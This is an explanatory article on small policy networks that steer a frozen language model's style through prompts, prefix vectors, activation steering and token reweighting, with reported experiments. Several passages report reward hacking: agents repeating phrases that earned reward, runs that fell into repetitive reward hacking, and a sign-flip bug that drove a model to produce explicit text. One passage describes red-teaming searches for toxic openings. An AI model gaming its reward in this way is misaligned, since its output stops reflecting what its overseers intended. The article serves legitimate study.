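# Steering a language model's style with a separate policy network

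## What is an auxiliary policy network?

An auxiliary policy network is a small neural network that chooses the manner of a larger language model's next reply, for instance whether to comfort, question or refuse. The larger model still writes every word, and its weights do not change. Papers also call the small network a planner, a controller, an adapter or a router.

In one conversation from ESConv, a dataset of emotional support conversations between people, a student whose school has closed because of the pandemic writes "I feel so frustrated." The helper could have given advice at once, but first asked why the student felt frustrated and made a suggestion later. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021) introduced ESConv, which labels each of the helper's messages with one of eight strategies. Two of these are Question, which *EmoDynamiX* (2024) defines as asking for information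 that helps the person articulate the problem, and Providing Suggestions, which it defines as proposing ways to get past the problem. *CauESC* (2024) divided the ESConv conversations into six parts and found that helpers usually explore with questions early on, then offer suggestions once they know what caused the distress.

*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives that decision to a small network, which reads the conversation and outputs one of the eight labels. If the label is Question, a lookup table supplies a sentence telling the therapist to ask the patient to elaborate. That sentence goes into the large model's prompt, and the large model writes the reply. If the label is Providing Suggestions, the large model writes advice instead.

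### The moving parts

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small change at the start of a reply can affect the rest of it.

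A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns text into probabilities. Freezing the weights means keeping them unchanged while something else trains. The base model is the large model whose weights are frozen. Activations are the vectors that the model computes for each token as the text passes through its layers. They are useful to a policy network because, unlike weights, they change with the text. *Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives its small network the last layer's activation at the last token of the conversation, which works as a compact summary of everything the two speakers have written.

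The policy network takes in a state, which is the conversation so far or the base model's internal summary of it. It outputs an action, such as a strategy label or a set of numbers that alters the base model's input. The rule that maps states to actions is called a policy, hence the network's name. The base model then writes a reply, the user answers, and the longer conversation becomes the new state. At some point the network receives a reward, a number that measures how well the conversation is going, which may come from a classifier, another language model or a person.

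Mathematicians call a loop of this kind a Markov decision process, provided that the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on earlier ones. Dialogue can meet this condition because the state can contain the whole conversation history. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T), where s is the state and a the action at each turn. Because the total counts, a question that brings no immediate reward can still be the best action if the answer makes a useful suggestion possible two turns later.

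Some researchers use the term "policy network" differently. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) call the language model itself the policy network and treat each token it writes as an action. This is a normal way to describe training a language model by reward, but it differs from steering the model with a separate network, so readers can't tell from the term alone which arrangement a paper uses.

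### A three-part test

A component counts as an auxiliary policy network if it meets three conditions.

1. It has learned parameters of its own, separate from those of the base model.
2. It makes a choice that depends on the context, and the choice reaches the base model before or while the model writes.
3. The base model's weights are the same after training as before.

Several common techniques come close.

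The same device can carry a style setting into the base model whether the setting is fixed or a policy network chooses it in response to the conversation. For example, a developer can add a steering vector to the model's activations to push the text towards a trait such as cheerfulness. This leaves the base model unchanged, but a fixed vector doesn't count as a policy network because it is the same whether the user is grieving or wants a recipe. A network that decided at each turn whether to add the vector, or how much of it, would count. The same distinction applies to prefixes, which are short runs of artificial tokens placed before the text. A developer can learn one prefix per style and leave it fixed, while Li and colleagues use a small network to compute a new prefix for every turn.

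An output filter is a classifier that reads a finished reply and blocks it if it is, for example, abusive. The filter has its own parameters, responds to context and leaves the base model unchanged. But it does not steer the base model, which writes the same reply it would have written without the filter. The distinction between filtering and steering is less clear if the system returns a blocked draft to the model with an instruction to rewrite it more gently, because the classifier's output then affects what the model writes next.

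A system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation, can't learn from experience. It can tell the model to ask before advising, and a capable model may apply that sensibly. A more elaborate version prompts the base model to name a suitable strategy and then follow it in the reply, so the choice of strategy depends on context. Deng and colleagues object that such schemes can plan no better than the frozen model already does, because they have no parameters to train. They were promoting a rival method, but it is true that these schemes only change the prompt and train nothing. Feedback can improve the prompt for one conversation, but the next conversation needs the same work again.

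Finally, fine-tuning continues the training of the base model and so changes its weights. Low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices that developers add alongside frozen weights to save memory, are harder to classify. De Langis and colleagues use them and class their work as fine-tuning. That seems right because the adapters alter the computation of every token, and the system has no separate decision about how to reply that one could inspect or replace.

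### Why separate strategy from wording?

Some early work trained a single network to learn both what to do and how to say it. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) built agents that bargained in English over books, hats and balls, with each side's values for the items hidden from the other. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. They then practised against a simulated partner and were trained with a policy gradient, a rule that makes an action more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the expected reward.

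In that system, every token was an action, so reaching a good deal reinforced every word that led to it, sensible or not. When the researchers updated both agents at once, the language drifted away from human English, so they froze one agent and added an imitation update after every four reward updates. With these changes, most of the new sentences were fluent. The tuned agent predicted human messages slightly less well than the imitator, but Lewis and colleagues warn that such a gap doesn't necessarily mean worse language and may reflect different decisions about what to say.

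He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, proposed separating the choice of a negotiating move from its wording. They collected 6,682 dialogues in which pairs of people haggled over items from the classified-ads site Craigslist, and built a system with three parts. Hand-written rules reduce each message to a rough move, such as proposing a price of $150. A neural network reads the sequence of moves and picks the next one from fewer than ten kinds, along with a price if the move needs one. A generator then finds a fitting sentence in a database of human messages and fills in the price. Reward training updates only the network that picks moves.

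They compared this with a network that produced words directly, and trained both for three goals: a good price, a fair price and a long conversation. People who had chatted with the systems rated each from 1 to 5 on how far it had shown reasonable human behaviour.

| Craigslist haggling | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward acts on words | 3.0 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Reward acts on moves | 3.3 | 2.8 to 3.0 |
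| Human partner | 4.3 | n/a |

The two systems performed about equally at first (the difference between 3.0 and 3.3 was not statistically significant) but diverged once reward was introduced. Three sentences made up 82% of the word-level system's output under the price goal, and all of it under the other two goals. Li and colleagues describe the older systems as becoming unintelligible, and a few of the printed chats fit that description, but judging by these figures, the more common failure was repeating a few phrases that earned reward.

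The comparison should be discounted somewhat for two reasons. First, the split system's generator is a lookup procedure, not a second neural network. It retrieves sentences that people wrote, so it is unlikely to produce gibberish however it is trained. Second, in their runs of the books-and-hats game, He and colleagues left out the imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues had used to keep the language stable, and the rival system might have lost less with them.

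The split also did not improve the strategy. When trained to get a good price, the move-picking network learned to name a figure and refuse to change it. It reached agreement in only 22% of its Craigslist chats, down from 84% before reward training. Its simulated partner usually gave in after a few turns, but real people got annoyed. The split keeps the sentences readable, but a faulty reward can still lead the network to choose bad moves.

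### The other route: train the model and hold it close

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a single network for both strategy and wording. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained the whole of the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model, to continue passages from novels in a given style, either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. Labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. About 5,000 of these picks were enough to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which continuation people will prefer. The researchers then updated GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored higher.

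Against drift they used a penalty. For an input x and a continuation y, the reward in training was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, ρ the original model, π the model in training and β the strength of the penalty. The logarithm grows whenever the new model favours a text much more than the old one did. Its average over the new model's own texts is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. For the happy style the team let it reach 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Spread over a continuation of 24 tokens, that means the tuned model gave its typical token about one and a half times the probability that the original gave it, which is a fairly short leash.

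Tuning worked well for style. Labellers preferred the tuned model to the original on 88% of passages for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. They also preferred it 77% of the time to a version trained with a classifier of product reviews, which suggests that human choices captured something the classifier's measure of positivity missed. However, the labellers came from the same pool as those whose choices trained the reward model, and Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation perilous. Two labellers chose the same continuation as the happiest only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

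The experiment also showed that the penalty matters a great deal when training can change every weight. Without it, and with the review classifier as the reward, the model continued a passage about a woman's love for a man with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" In another run, a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The text stayed fluent, but because the labellers had been told to mark down sexually explicit writing, the model learned to produce only that, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep during the run and didn't notice until training had finished. With the same bug, a network that could only pick among eight support strategies would presumably have chosen the least helpful one each time, but it could not have taught the base model to write anything new.

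Fine-tuning from human preferences became a large field, and work on style has continued within it. de Langis and colleagues trained Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights, to combine styles by adding up the scores of several classifiers. When the target was text that was both negative and informal, their best weighting of the scores produced both styles in 60% of outputs, against 39% for a plain sum of the classifiers' probabilities. They kept the KL penalty and discarded runs whose KL divergence exceeded 20, because they had seen such runs fall into repetitive reward hacking, where the model raises its score without producing the behaviour the score was meant to measure.

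More recent work has returned to the split design, with a large language model in place of the sentence database. Li and colleagues credit the 2018 work and follow it for the same reason, which is that freezing the language model limits how much training on reward can change the language. Deng and colleagues add practical reasons: the owners of commercial models do not release the weights, fine-tuning a large open model for every application is expensive, and a developer can swap one small network for another when the task changes. Not every design has all of these advantages. A network that outputs a written instruction can steer a model over the internet, while one that reads activations and inserts artificial tokens needs access to the model's internals.

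The networks also differ in how well they protect the language model's wording. Deng and colleagues' network has eight possible actions in emotional support, each an ordinary English sentence. Li and colleagues' network outputs 64 continuous numbers, which a fixed matrix expands into two artificial tokens, and some settings of those numbers may correspond to no instruction that a person would write. The wider range lets the network steer the model in ways that no list of strategies contains, but it also gives a badly chosen reward more room to spoil the wording.

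## By what means can it change the text?

A policy network can change the text by adding words to the base model's prompt, inserting vectors that don't correspond to any particular word, altering activations partway through the computation, or adjusting the output probabilities. These methods differ most in how much access to the base model they need.

| Means | When the network acts | What it needs from the base model | Cost of running it |
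|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a written instruction | Once per turn | Text in, text out | One pass of a small network and a sentence of extra prompt |
| Composing a prompt | Once per prompt token | Text in, text out | One pass per prompt token, or nothing if the prompt is then fixed |
| Prefix vectors | Usually once per turn | A way to feed in vectors instead of words | One pass, and a few extra positions for the base model to process |
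| Additions to activations | Once per turn or per token | Activations inside the layers | One vector addition per token at each steered layer, plus the network |
| Reweighted probabilities | At every token of the reply | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | One pass of a second language model per token |

The table runs from the least access to the most, except for reweighting next-token probabilities. Reweighting requires less access than prefix vectors or activations do, because a company can sell these probabilities without revealing anything else about its model.

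### Choosing an instruction

Suppose a developer has written K instructions, m₁ to m_K. The policy network π looks at the state s and gives each instruction a probability. A program draws one of them, a, and the base model p writes a reply y to the conversation x with that instruction in its prompt:

a ~ π(a | s), y ~ p(y | m_a, x)

The symbol ~ means the item on its left is drawn at random from the distribution on its right. The emotional-support planner of Deng, Zhang and colleagues works this way, with K = 8.

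The formula doesn't guarantee that the base model will follow the network's instructions, so the method's effect depends on how reliably the model follows instructions in general. The network can also select only from a list of options written in advance, so it can't request a reply halfway between asking and advising unless that option is on the list.

### Composing a prompt

A network can also write the prompt itself, one token at a time. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPROMPT*, built a system of this kind (a different Deng from the one behind the planner). For a prompt z of T tokens, training looks for the policy that maximises the expected reward

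R(y), where y ~ p(y | z, x) and z ~ π(z₁ | x) · π(z₂ | z₁, x) · … · π(z_T | z₁ … z_T₋₁, x)

Trying every prompt is hopeless. With five tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, there are around 3 × 10²³ of them.

Most of the policy network in RLPrompt is distilGPT-2, an existing language model with 82 million weights, which stays frozen. This small model turns the prompt so far into a vector, an added layer alters that vector, and the small model's output stage converts the result into probabilities for the next prompt token. The finished prompt then goes to the base model, which can be a different and much larger one. Training uses the reward for the base model's output to update only the added layer, and it doesn't require access to the base model's internals.

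Their test of style was to rewrite Yelp reviews from negative to positive or the reverse while keeping the content, so that "The food is disgusting" might become "The food is delicious". The reward was the sum of a content score and a style score. Some sentences need only one changed word and so earn high rewards under almost any prompt, which made the raw reward a poor guide. The researchers therefore tried a batch of prompts on each sentence and replaced each reward by

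(R − mean of the batch) / (standard deviation of the batch)

which measures how good a prompt is for that sentence. Without this step, training easily collapsed at the original settings.

The base model in the main comparison was the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights. Classifiers and similar automatic measures gave these scores, where the joint score multiplies the three measures sentence by sentence and then averages:

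| Yelp rewriting | Content | Style | Fluency | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 37.4 | 94.8 | 97.6 | 33.6 |
| Prompts written by people | 64.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 53.4 |
| RLPrompt | 72.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned with rewards | 78.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 59.6 |

Surprisingly, the model scored 94.8 for style with no prompt. This is probably because, like the prompted systems, it wrote 32 candidates per sentence and kept the one with the highest reward, which included style. Selection was therefore probably responsible for most of the change in style, while the learned prompt mainly improved fidelity to the original sentence. Generating 32 candidates also adds much more computation to each use than the prompt does.

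Human annotators then rated 100 outputs from each system on a five-point scale, with five annotators per output. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher overall (4.72) than RLPrompt (4.63), and the human-written prompts scored 4.49. RLPrompt's learned prompt came close to fine-tuning without changing the base model's weights, but although it had led on the automatic joint score, it did not lead in the human ratings.

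The prompts were mostly nonsense, so a developer can't tell what they do by reading them. One that worked well for changing sentiment was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When Deng, Wang and colleagues restricted the network to fluent prompts, it produced phrases such as "I love my life (", and the content score fell from 72.1 to 52.4. Prompts learned on a small model often worked as well or better on a larger one, but prompts learned on a large model lost much of their effect on a smaller one. A developer can therefore save compute by learning a prompt on a small model and using it on a larger one.

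After training, the researchers discarded the trained layer and deployed only the prompt, a fixed string that no longer depends on context. Keeping the network would be easy, since it already takes the input sentence into account during training. It would then generate five new tokens for each input, requiring five passes through a model that is tiny by current standards.

More recent work has gone back to lists. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS* (short for Reinforcement Prompt Selection), trained a network to question a reluctant legal client. Its actions are written questioning styles drawn from legal practice, such as open-ended exploration, narrow confirmation of evidence, and confronting the client with gaps in the story. At each of ten rounds the network, which has four layers and at most 128 units in each hidden one, sees the facts gathered so far and the conversation. It estimates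 the future reward of each style and picks the best. The reward is the share of the remaining distance to the truth that the round closed:

r_t = (d_t₋₁ − d_t) / d_t₋₁

Dividing by the remaining distance keeps the reward from fading late in the conversation, when little is left to find.

The cases came from Chinese criminal records. By the end of the dialogues, the information the network had recovered was closer to the record than what any single fixed style had recovered. The network also beat a language model that wrote a new strategy before every round, and a version of RLPrompt trained on the same reward. That version of RLPrompt mostly did no better than the fixed styles. Wang and colleagues argue that composing prompts from tokens makes poor use of expert knowledge. That seems plausible, though choosing among a handful of sensible prompts also takes far less trial and error than searching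 through 10²³ strings.

The result has some weak points. The client was a language model instructed to give unfavourable facts honestly when asked about them directly, and real defendants may not be so forthcoming. The similarity score averages over the facts the system extracted, so missing a fact doesn't lower the score. The task also concerns information rather than tone, although choosing between an open question and a confrontational one is a choice of manner that would carry over to other conversations.

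### Vectors in place of words

A language model starts by looking up a vector for each input token, called the token's embedding. A prefix vector goes in at this point, where an embedding would normally be, and need not match any word. If a network f turns the state s into K such vectors, the base model processes

[ S₁, …, S_K, e(x₁), …, e(x_n) ], with S = f(s)

where e(x₁) is the embedding of the first real token. Everything after that is ordinary computation. Dialogue Action Tokens, the system with 64-number actions, does this once per turn with K = 2, so the base model has only two more positions to process.

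Niimi (2026), in *The Mouth Is Not the Brain*, used prefix vectors to make a frozen GPT-2 write smartphone reviews from a customer's point of view. The state lies outside the text and consists of 160 yes-or-no facts about the customer and the purchase, including brand, price tier and star rating. A separately trained model compresses these facts into a summary, which a small network turns into prefix vectors. This network learned by imitating about 53,000 Amazon reviews, not from a reward, so the training signal had to pass back through GPT-2 to reach it.

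Niimi used cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, to measure how well each system predicted real reviews. The full system scored 3.32, a prompt with one example scored 3.59, and a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, which had overfitted badly, scored 4.74. Changing one fact about the customer changed the generated reviews to match. When Niimi instead put the same details into a long written prompt, GPT-2 repeated the word "Review". That failure was due more to GPT-2's limits than to prompting. A modern model would handle the longer prompt easily, so these results are weaker evidence today for using vectors instead of words.

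Vectors can also go in deeper. At some layer, the model has computed an activation h for the current token, and the program replaces it with

h′ = h + α(s) · v

where v is a steering vector and α is a strength that the policy network sets. A common way to get v is to average the activations over cheerful texts, average them again over neutral texts, and subtract. Weighted Activation Steering, a method for making a model refuse harmful requests, has a small network choose the strength, and PiLM, a method for controlling attributes of text, shifts the model's internal state. The addition itself costs almost nothing beside the matrix multiplications that produce h. The network can act at every token or hold one setting for a whole turn, but the developer must be able to interrupt the model's computation, and hosted commercial models generally don't allow that.

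In most layers there is no simple formula for what the addition does to the text, because the changed activation passes through all the layers above. The exception is the very end. There the model gives each word w a score, the dot product of h with that word's output vector u_w, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. Adding αv just before this step gives

p′(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(α · u_w · v)

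so each word's probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the word lines up with v. Doubling α squares every factor. This is one reason why a strength that slightly warms the text at one setting can swamp the model's own preferences at a setting not much higher.

### Reweighting every token

The policy network can also supply those factors directly. It gives its own probability q to every word in the vocabulary, and the program multiplies the two distributions and rescales:

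p′(w) = p(w) · q(w) / Z

Z is the sum of all the products, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model is about to finish the sentence "The evening was" and has three candidates:

| Next word | Base model | Policy network | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| wonderful | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| awful | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

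The most likely word changes from "fine" to "wonderful". "Awful" drops to a third of its former probability, although both models gave it 0.1, because a word becomes less likely whenever q(w) is below Z, here 0.34, and more likely whenever it is above. A network that gave all three words the same probability would change nothing, and one that gave a word zero would rule it out. The base model can rule out a word in the same way, which helps to keep the result fluent, because a word that makes no sense in the sentence stays unlikely however high a probability the network gives it.

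The product has a close link with fine-tuning under a KL penalty. With the penalised reward of Ziegler and colleagues, and the same symbols, the best possible result is

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z

which is again the original model times a factor that favours high reward. In principle, then, a separate network that learned the right factor for each token could reproduce what fine-tuning aims at. How close a small network gets in practice is a question for experiment.

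Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023) ran that experiment in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*. Their policy network, which they call an adapter, is a language model with the same vocabulary as the base model. During training, the two models write text together by the product rule, a classifier scores the text, and reinforcement learning updates only the adapter. When the base model is impractical to run thousands of times, a model that is easier to run takes its place during training, either a smaller one from the same family or one trained to imitate the base model's outputs.

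The main test measured toxicity. The system wrote 25 continuations for each opening passage, and the Perspective API, an online service, rated how offensive each one was. Plain GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the openings. The adapter reduced this to 3.1% and barely changed fluency. Fine-tuning GPT-2 itself with the same learning method did slightly worse, at 3.5%.

The adapter trained with GPT-2 also worked on GPT-3 without further training, cutting the toxicity rate from 19.7% to 5.6%. An adapter trained with an imitation of GPT-3 cut it to 2.8%. However, these rates come from the Perspective API, which also supplied the reward during training. When people compared pairs of continuations, they found the best adapter's text less toxic than GPT-3's in 18% of pairs and more toxic in 5%, and apparently saw no difference in the rest. The effect is real, but readers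 would notice it much less often than the automatic scores imply.

A second test is closer to conversational style. The base model was BlenderBot, a chatbot with three billion weights, and the task was to answer provocative messages safely. When the adapter was trained only for safety, it scored 0.85 by giving bland replies such as "I'm not sure". Lu and colleagues then changed the reward to the safety score multiplied by scores for coherence and engagement. Safety was then 0.78, compared with 0.53 for plain BlenderBot, and engagement was 1.91, compared with 1.32. The choice of reward shaped the chatbot's style as much as the mechanism did. Human judges rated the steered chatbot about as safe as the ChatGPT of the time and a little more coherent, partly because ChatGPT often gave stock refusals.

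Running a second language model at every token takes time. With GPT-2 as the base, generating a sentence took 0.08 seconds with the adapter and 0.03 without it. That adapter had 774 million weights, as many as the base model, though it was small compared with GPT-3. A much smaller adapter, which the researchers put at about a thousandth of GPT-3's size, did nearly as well on toxicity. They also report that steering GPT-3 to use given keywords in order cost $28.59 in fees, against $156.82 to fine-tune it. Those figures exclude their own computing, which came to about 3,000 GPU hours over all the experiments.

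The main obstacle is that the program needs the base model's probabilities at every step, which GPT-4 did not provide when Lu and colleagues wrote. Their base models are all now several generations old, and the size of the gains may not carry over to models that are already polite by default. The mechanism doesn't depend on the model's age, and others have used variants of it. CriticControl, for example, reweights tokens by a prediction of how well the text will turn out. Dialogue Action Tokens and Weighted Activation Steering, which both came later, act inside the model instead. There, one small change can affect a whole reply, and no second language model has to run beside the first.

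### Control tags

Unlike these methods, which use the base model as it is, control tags require the base model to learn what they mean. Before training, a classifier labels each passage of the training text by the behaviour it contains. The labels are special tokens in the text, so the model learns to predict them along with the words. When the model later writes, a program can insert a tag to call for a behaviour, or set a tag's probability to zero to rule the behaviour out.

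In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested the idea with just two tags, "good" and "bad". They trained models with 124 million weights from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. In the toxicity experiment, a classifier scored every sentence, and the researchers put "good" before acceptable sentences and "bad" before offensive ones. They left about 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability. To generate text, they started with the "good" tag and prevented the model from generating either tag after that. This method is called conditional training because the model learns the probability of the text given the tag.

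Tags let the model learn from a bad sentence without imitating it. The average toxicity score of the model's writing was 0.0011 with tags, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. The tagged model lost little general ability, averaging 71.4 on eight tests of language understanding against the ordinary model's 72.1. Removing offensive documents from the training data also reduced toxicity. Filtering worked in two further experiments as well, on personal information and on badly formatted computer code, but in those it reduced general ability more than tagging did.

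In the experiment on personal information, models also leaked less when they had feedback from the beginning of training (0.0013 items per character) than when they received it only in the second half (0.0018). Tags can be added to an existing model, but in this experiment introducing them late worked less well.

The tags did not guarantee inoffensive text. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for openings that would provoke offensive text, over ten rounds. The worst opening found for the ordinary model produced an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the tagged model, but the tagged model's average was still rising when the search ended. A model can write something offensive under the "good" tag because the tag stands for what the classifier accepted in training, and the model has learned that imperfectly. The toxicity scores also came from the same classifier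 that had labelled the training data, and the models were very small.

*How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, Dearnaley's forum post responding to this work, proposes a much larger set of tags, including one for each emotion. A passage by or about someone in a rage would carry the tag "angry". A program for writing fiction could let such tags appear freely, while a customer-service bot could ban "angry" and "rude" whatever the customer wrote. A program could also raise or lower a tag's probability rather than require or ban it, which would allow for a character who rarely loses their temper but can be provoked. Dearnaley adds that a program could change these settings while the model writes, "using any logic you want".

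The probability the model gives to a banned tag would also be useful. Suppose an insult from a customer leads the model to give "angry" a probability of 0.30 at the start of the next sentence. The program sets this to zero and divides the other probabilities by 0.7, so "calm", for example, goes from 0.10 to 0.14. The original 0.30 would still measure how close the model came to an angry reply, and a system could flag the conversation or pass it to a person when that number is high.

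Dearnaley proposes this method without reporting any experiment, and acknowledges several difficulties in the post. Someone has to choose the categories in advance, and estimates of the number of human emotions range from 6 to 90. Yes-or-no tags impose a sharp boundary on something that varies by degree, although tags could include levels of intensity. Adversaries can probably fool the classifier that the model has learned, as they can fool others. Changing the set of tags requires relabelling the data and retraining the model, though fine-tuning might be enough for trials.

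Tags make it possible to steer the model's style, but something else has to choose them. Korbak and colleagues always set the tag to "good" in their experiment, which by the three-part test makes it a fixed style and not a policy network. A policy network could set the tags instead. At the start of each sentence it would take in the conversation and output one weight per tag, and the program would multiply the base model's tag probabilities by those weights, as in the example with "wonderful" and "awful" but over a few dozen tags instead of the whole vocabulary. Neither Korbak and colleagues nor Dearnaley built such a network. It would combine advantages that the other means offer separately, since a person could read its actions, as with a list of instructions, and it could set them by degrees, as with a steering vector. A small network acting once per sentence would be enough, but only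 someone able to train a base model on tagged text could use this method.

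## How is the network trained?

A new policy network has random weights, so at first its choices have nothing to do with the conversation. Training can adjust the weights using three kinds of signal: examples of what a person did in the same situation, numbers that the network should output, or a reward for what happened after it acted. Developers often combine these. Lewis and colleagues, for instance, trained their bargaining agents to imitate people, then trained them further with a reward.

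### Imitation and regression

Suppose a dataset contains many situations s and, for each one, the action a* that a person chose. Imitation training makes those actions more probable by minimising the loss

L = − Σ log π(a* | s)

If the network gives Question a probability of 0.25 where the human helper asked a question, that example adds 1.39 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 1 it adds nothing. The emotional-support planner of Deng, Zhang and colleagues can start by training on human strategy labels in this way. Imitation takes little compute because no language model has to generate text during training, but the network copies people's mistakes along with their good choices.

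Some datasets contain the text people wrote but don't label the choice behind it. In that case, training adjusts the policy network so that the steered base model gives the text a higher probability. Niimi's review writer was trained this way, and the method requires access to the base model's internals.

Regression suits a network that outputs an amount. The loss is the squared gap between the output f(s) and a target y:

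L = (f(s) − y)²

A network that sets the strength of a steering vector, like the one in Weighted Activation Steering, could be trained by regression, with targets of 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. For most aspects of style, nobody knows the right target. A person can tell that a reply was too cold, but not that the warmth setting should have been 0.62. Regression is more useful as part of reward training, where the target is a future reward that the system later observes.

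### Learning from a reward

Training with a reward doesn't require anyone to know the right action in advance. The network tries an action, the base model writes text, and the network receives a score. The score may come from a person or a commercial service, so we usually can't compute how it would change if the network's weights changed slightly. The policy gradient makes it possible to train the network without this calculation.

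Training looks for the weights θ that maximise the expected reward J. Gradient ascent repeatedly takes a step uphill, θ ← θ + η ∇J, where η is the step size. For a single decision, J is the sum over actions of π(a | s) · R(a). Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the slope of J is

∇J = E[ (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here b is a baseline, usually the reward expected before the network acted. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so it doesn't matter how it was obtained.

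Take a network with two actions, asking and advising. It holds one score for each, both 0, and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and normalising, which gives 0.5 each. It happens to ask, and the reward is 1 where the baseline was 0.4. With a step size of 1, the update goes as follows:

| | Ask | Advise |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slope of log π(ask) for each score | +0.5 | −0.5 |
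| Slope × (1 − 0.4) | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| New score | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Probability after | 0.65 | 0.35 |

A second success of the same kind would raise the probability of asking to only 0.74, because the slope shrinks as an action becomes more probable. Imitation uses the same update with (R − b) fixed at 1, so it would have raised the probability of asking to 0.73 at the first step, regardless of how the conversation turned out.

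The baseline matters most when an action earns a low reward. If the question had earned 0.2, an update without a baseline would still have raised its probability, to 0.55, because the reward was positive. With the baseline of 0.4, the probability falls to 0.45. Over many draws, the updates with and without a baseline are the same on average because the baseline's contribution cancels out, but those with a baseline are much less noisy. RLPrompt subtracted the batch mean for the same purpose.

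In a conversation, R is usually the sum of all rewards from that turn onwards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per turn.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, show why it helps to credit the action itself. They trained an agent to cross a small grid by either an upper or a lower route, then tried to make it prefer the upper one without changing its weights. The usual way to build a steering vector, subtracting average activations, fails here because the activation at the fork, where the agent decides, is identical on both routes. The resulting vector describes only where the agent ended up. Built from one demonstration of each route, it left the probability of the upper route at 0.40, compared with 0.43 for the unsteered agent. A vector built from the policy gradient on the same two demonstrations raised the probability to 0.82.

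That vector is fixed, so it isn't a policy network. Poupart and colleagues tested it on the grid, chess and simulated football, but not on language. A similar problem could occur in text, since the activation before the first word of a reply is the same whether the reply turns out warm or cold. But vectors built by subtraction often work in language models, so the problem is probably milder there.

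### The penalty for drifting away

Reward training often includes the KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used in fine-tuning. If p is the base model's distribution over replies to a prompt x, and q is the steered one, the objective is to maximise

E[ R(x, y) ] − λ · KL(q ‖ p), where y ~ q

λ sets the strength of the penalty on drift, as β did there. Suppose only two replies are possible, the base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the first reply. It gives that reply 73% of the time with λ = 1, 88% of the time with λ = 0.5, and almost always with λ = 0.1.

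The penalty lowers the reward the network achieves, but it keeps the output more varied and gives some protection against a faulty reward. A classifier's scores are most reliable on text that resembles its training data, and the base model's ordinary writing is much more likely to resemble that data than the strange text that training without the penalty can produce. The penalty matters less when the network only picks among written instructions than when it changes activations or token probabilities directly.

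Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, measured the effect of several penalties. Their method searches for a fresh set of steering vectors for each prompt, guided by a reward model. On 100 prompts, with a base model of 1.2 billion weights, they found:

| | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 unsteered replies | 8.89 | n/a |
| Steering, no penalty | 9.31 | 162 |
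| Steering, their penalty | 9.60 | 48 |
| Steering, KL estimated from samples | 8.49 | 120 |
| Steering, penalty on the vectors' length | 8.39 | 0.9 |

Their penalty removed about 70% of the drift, apparently without lowering the reward. The reward's rise from 9.31 to 9.60 may be noise, since scores varied by about 3 points from prompt to prompt, but the fall in divergence is too large to be noise. Penalising the vectors' length was worse than using no penalty, because it held the model so close to its usual behaviour that steering did worse than picking the best of 256 ordinary replies.

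It is harder to penalise KL divergence directly than the formula suggests. The divergence for a whole reply is a sum over its tokens, but a change to an early token also changes which later texts occur, and estimates of that effect from samples are noisy. Entesari and colleagues use an approximation instead. As in the earlier formula for steering just before the output, a vector v changes the score of each word w by u_w · v, and for small changes

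KL ≈ ½ · Var( u_w · v )

with the variance taken over the base model's next-word probabilities. Raising every word's score equally has no variance and costs nothing, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same.

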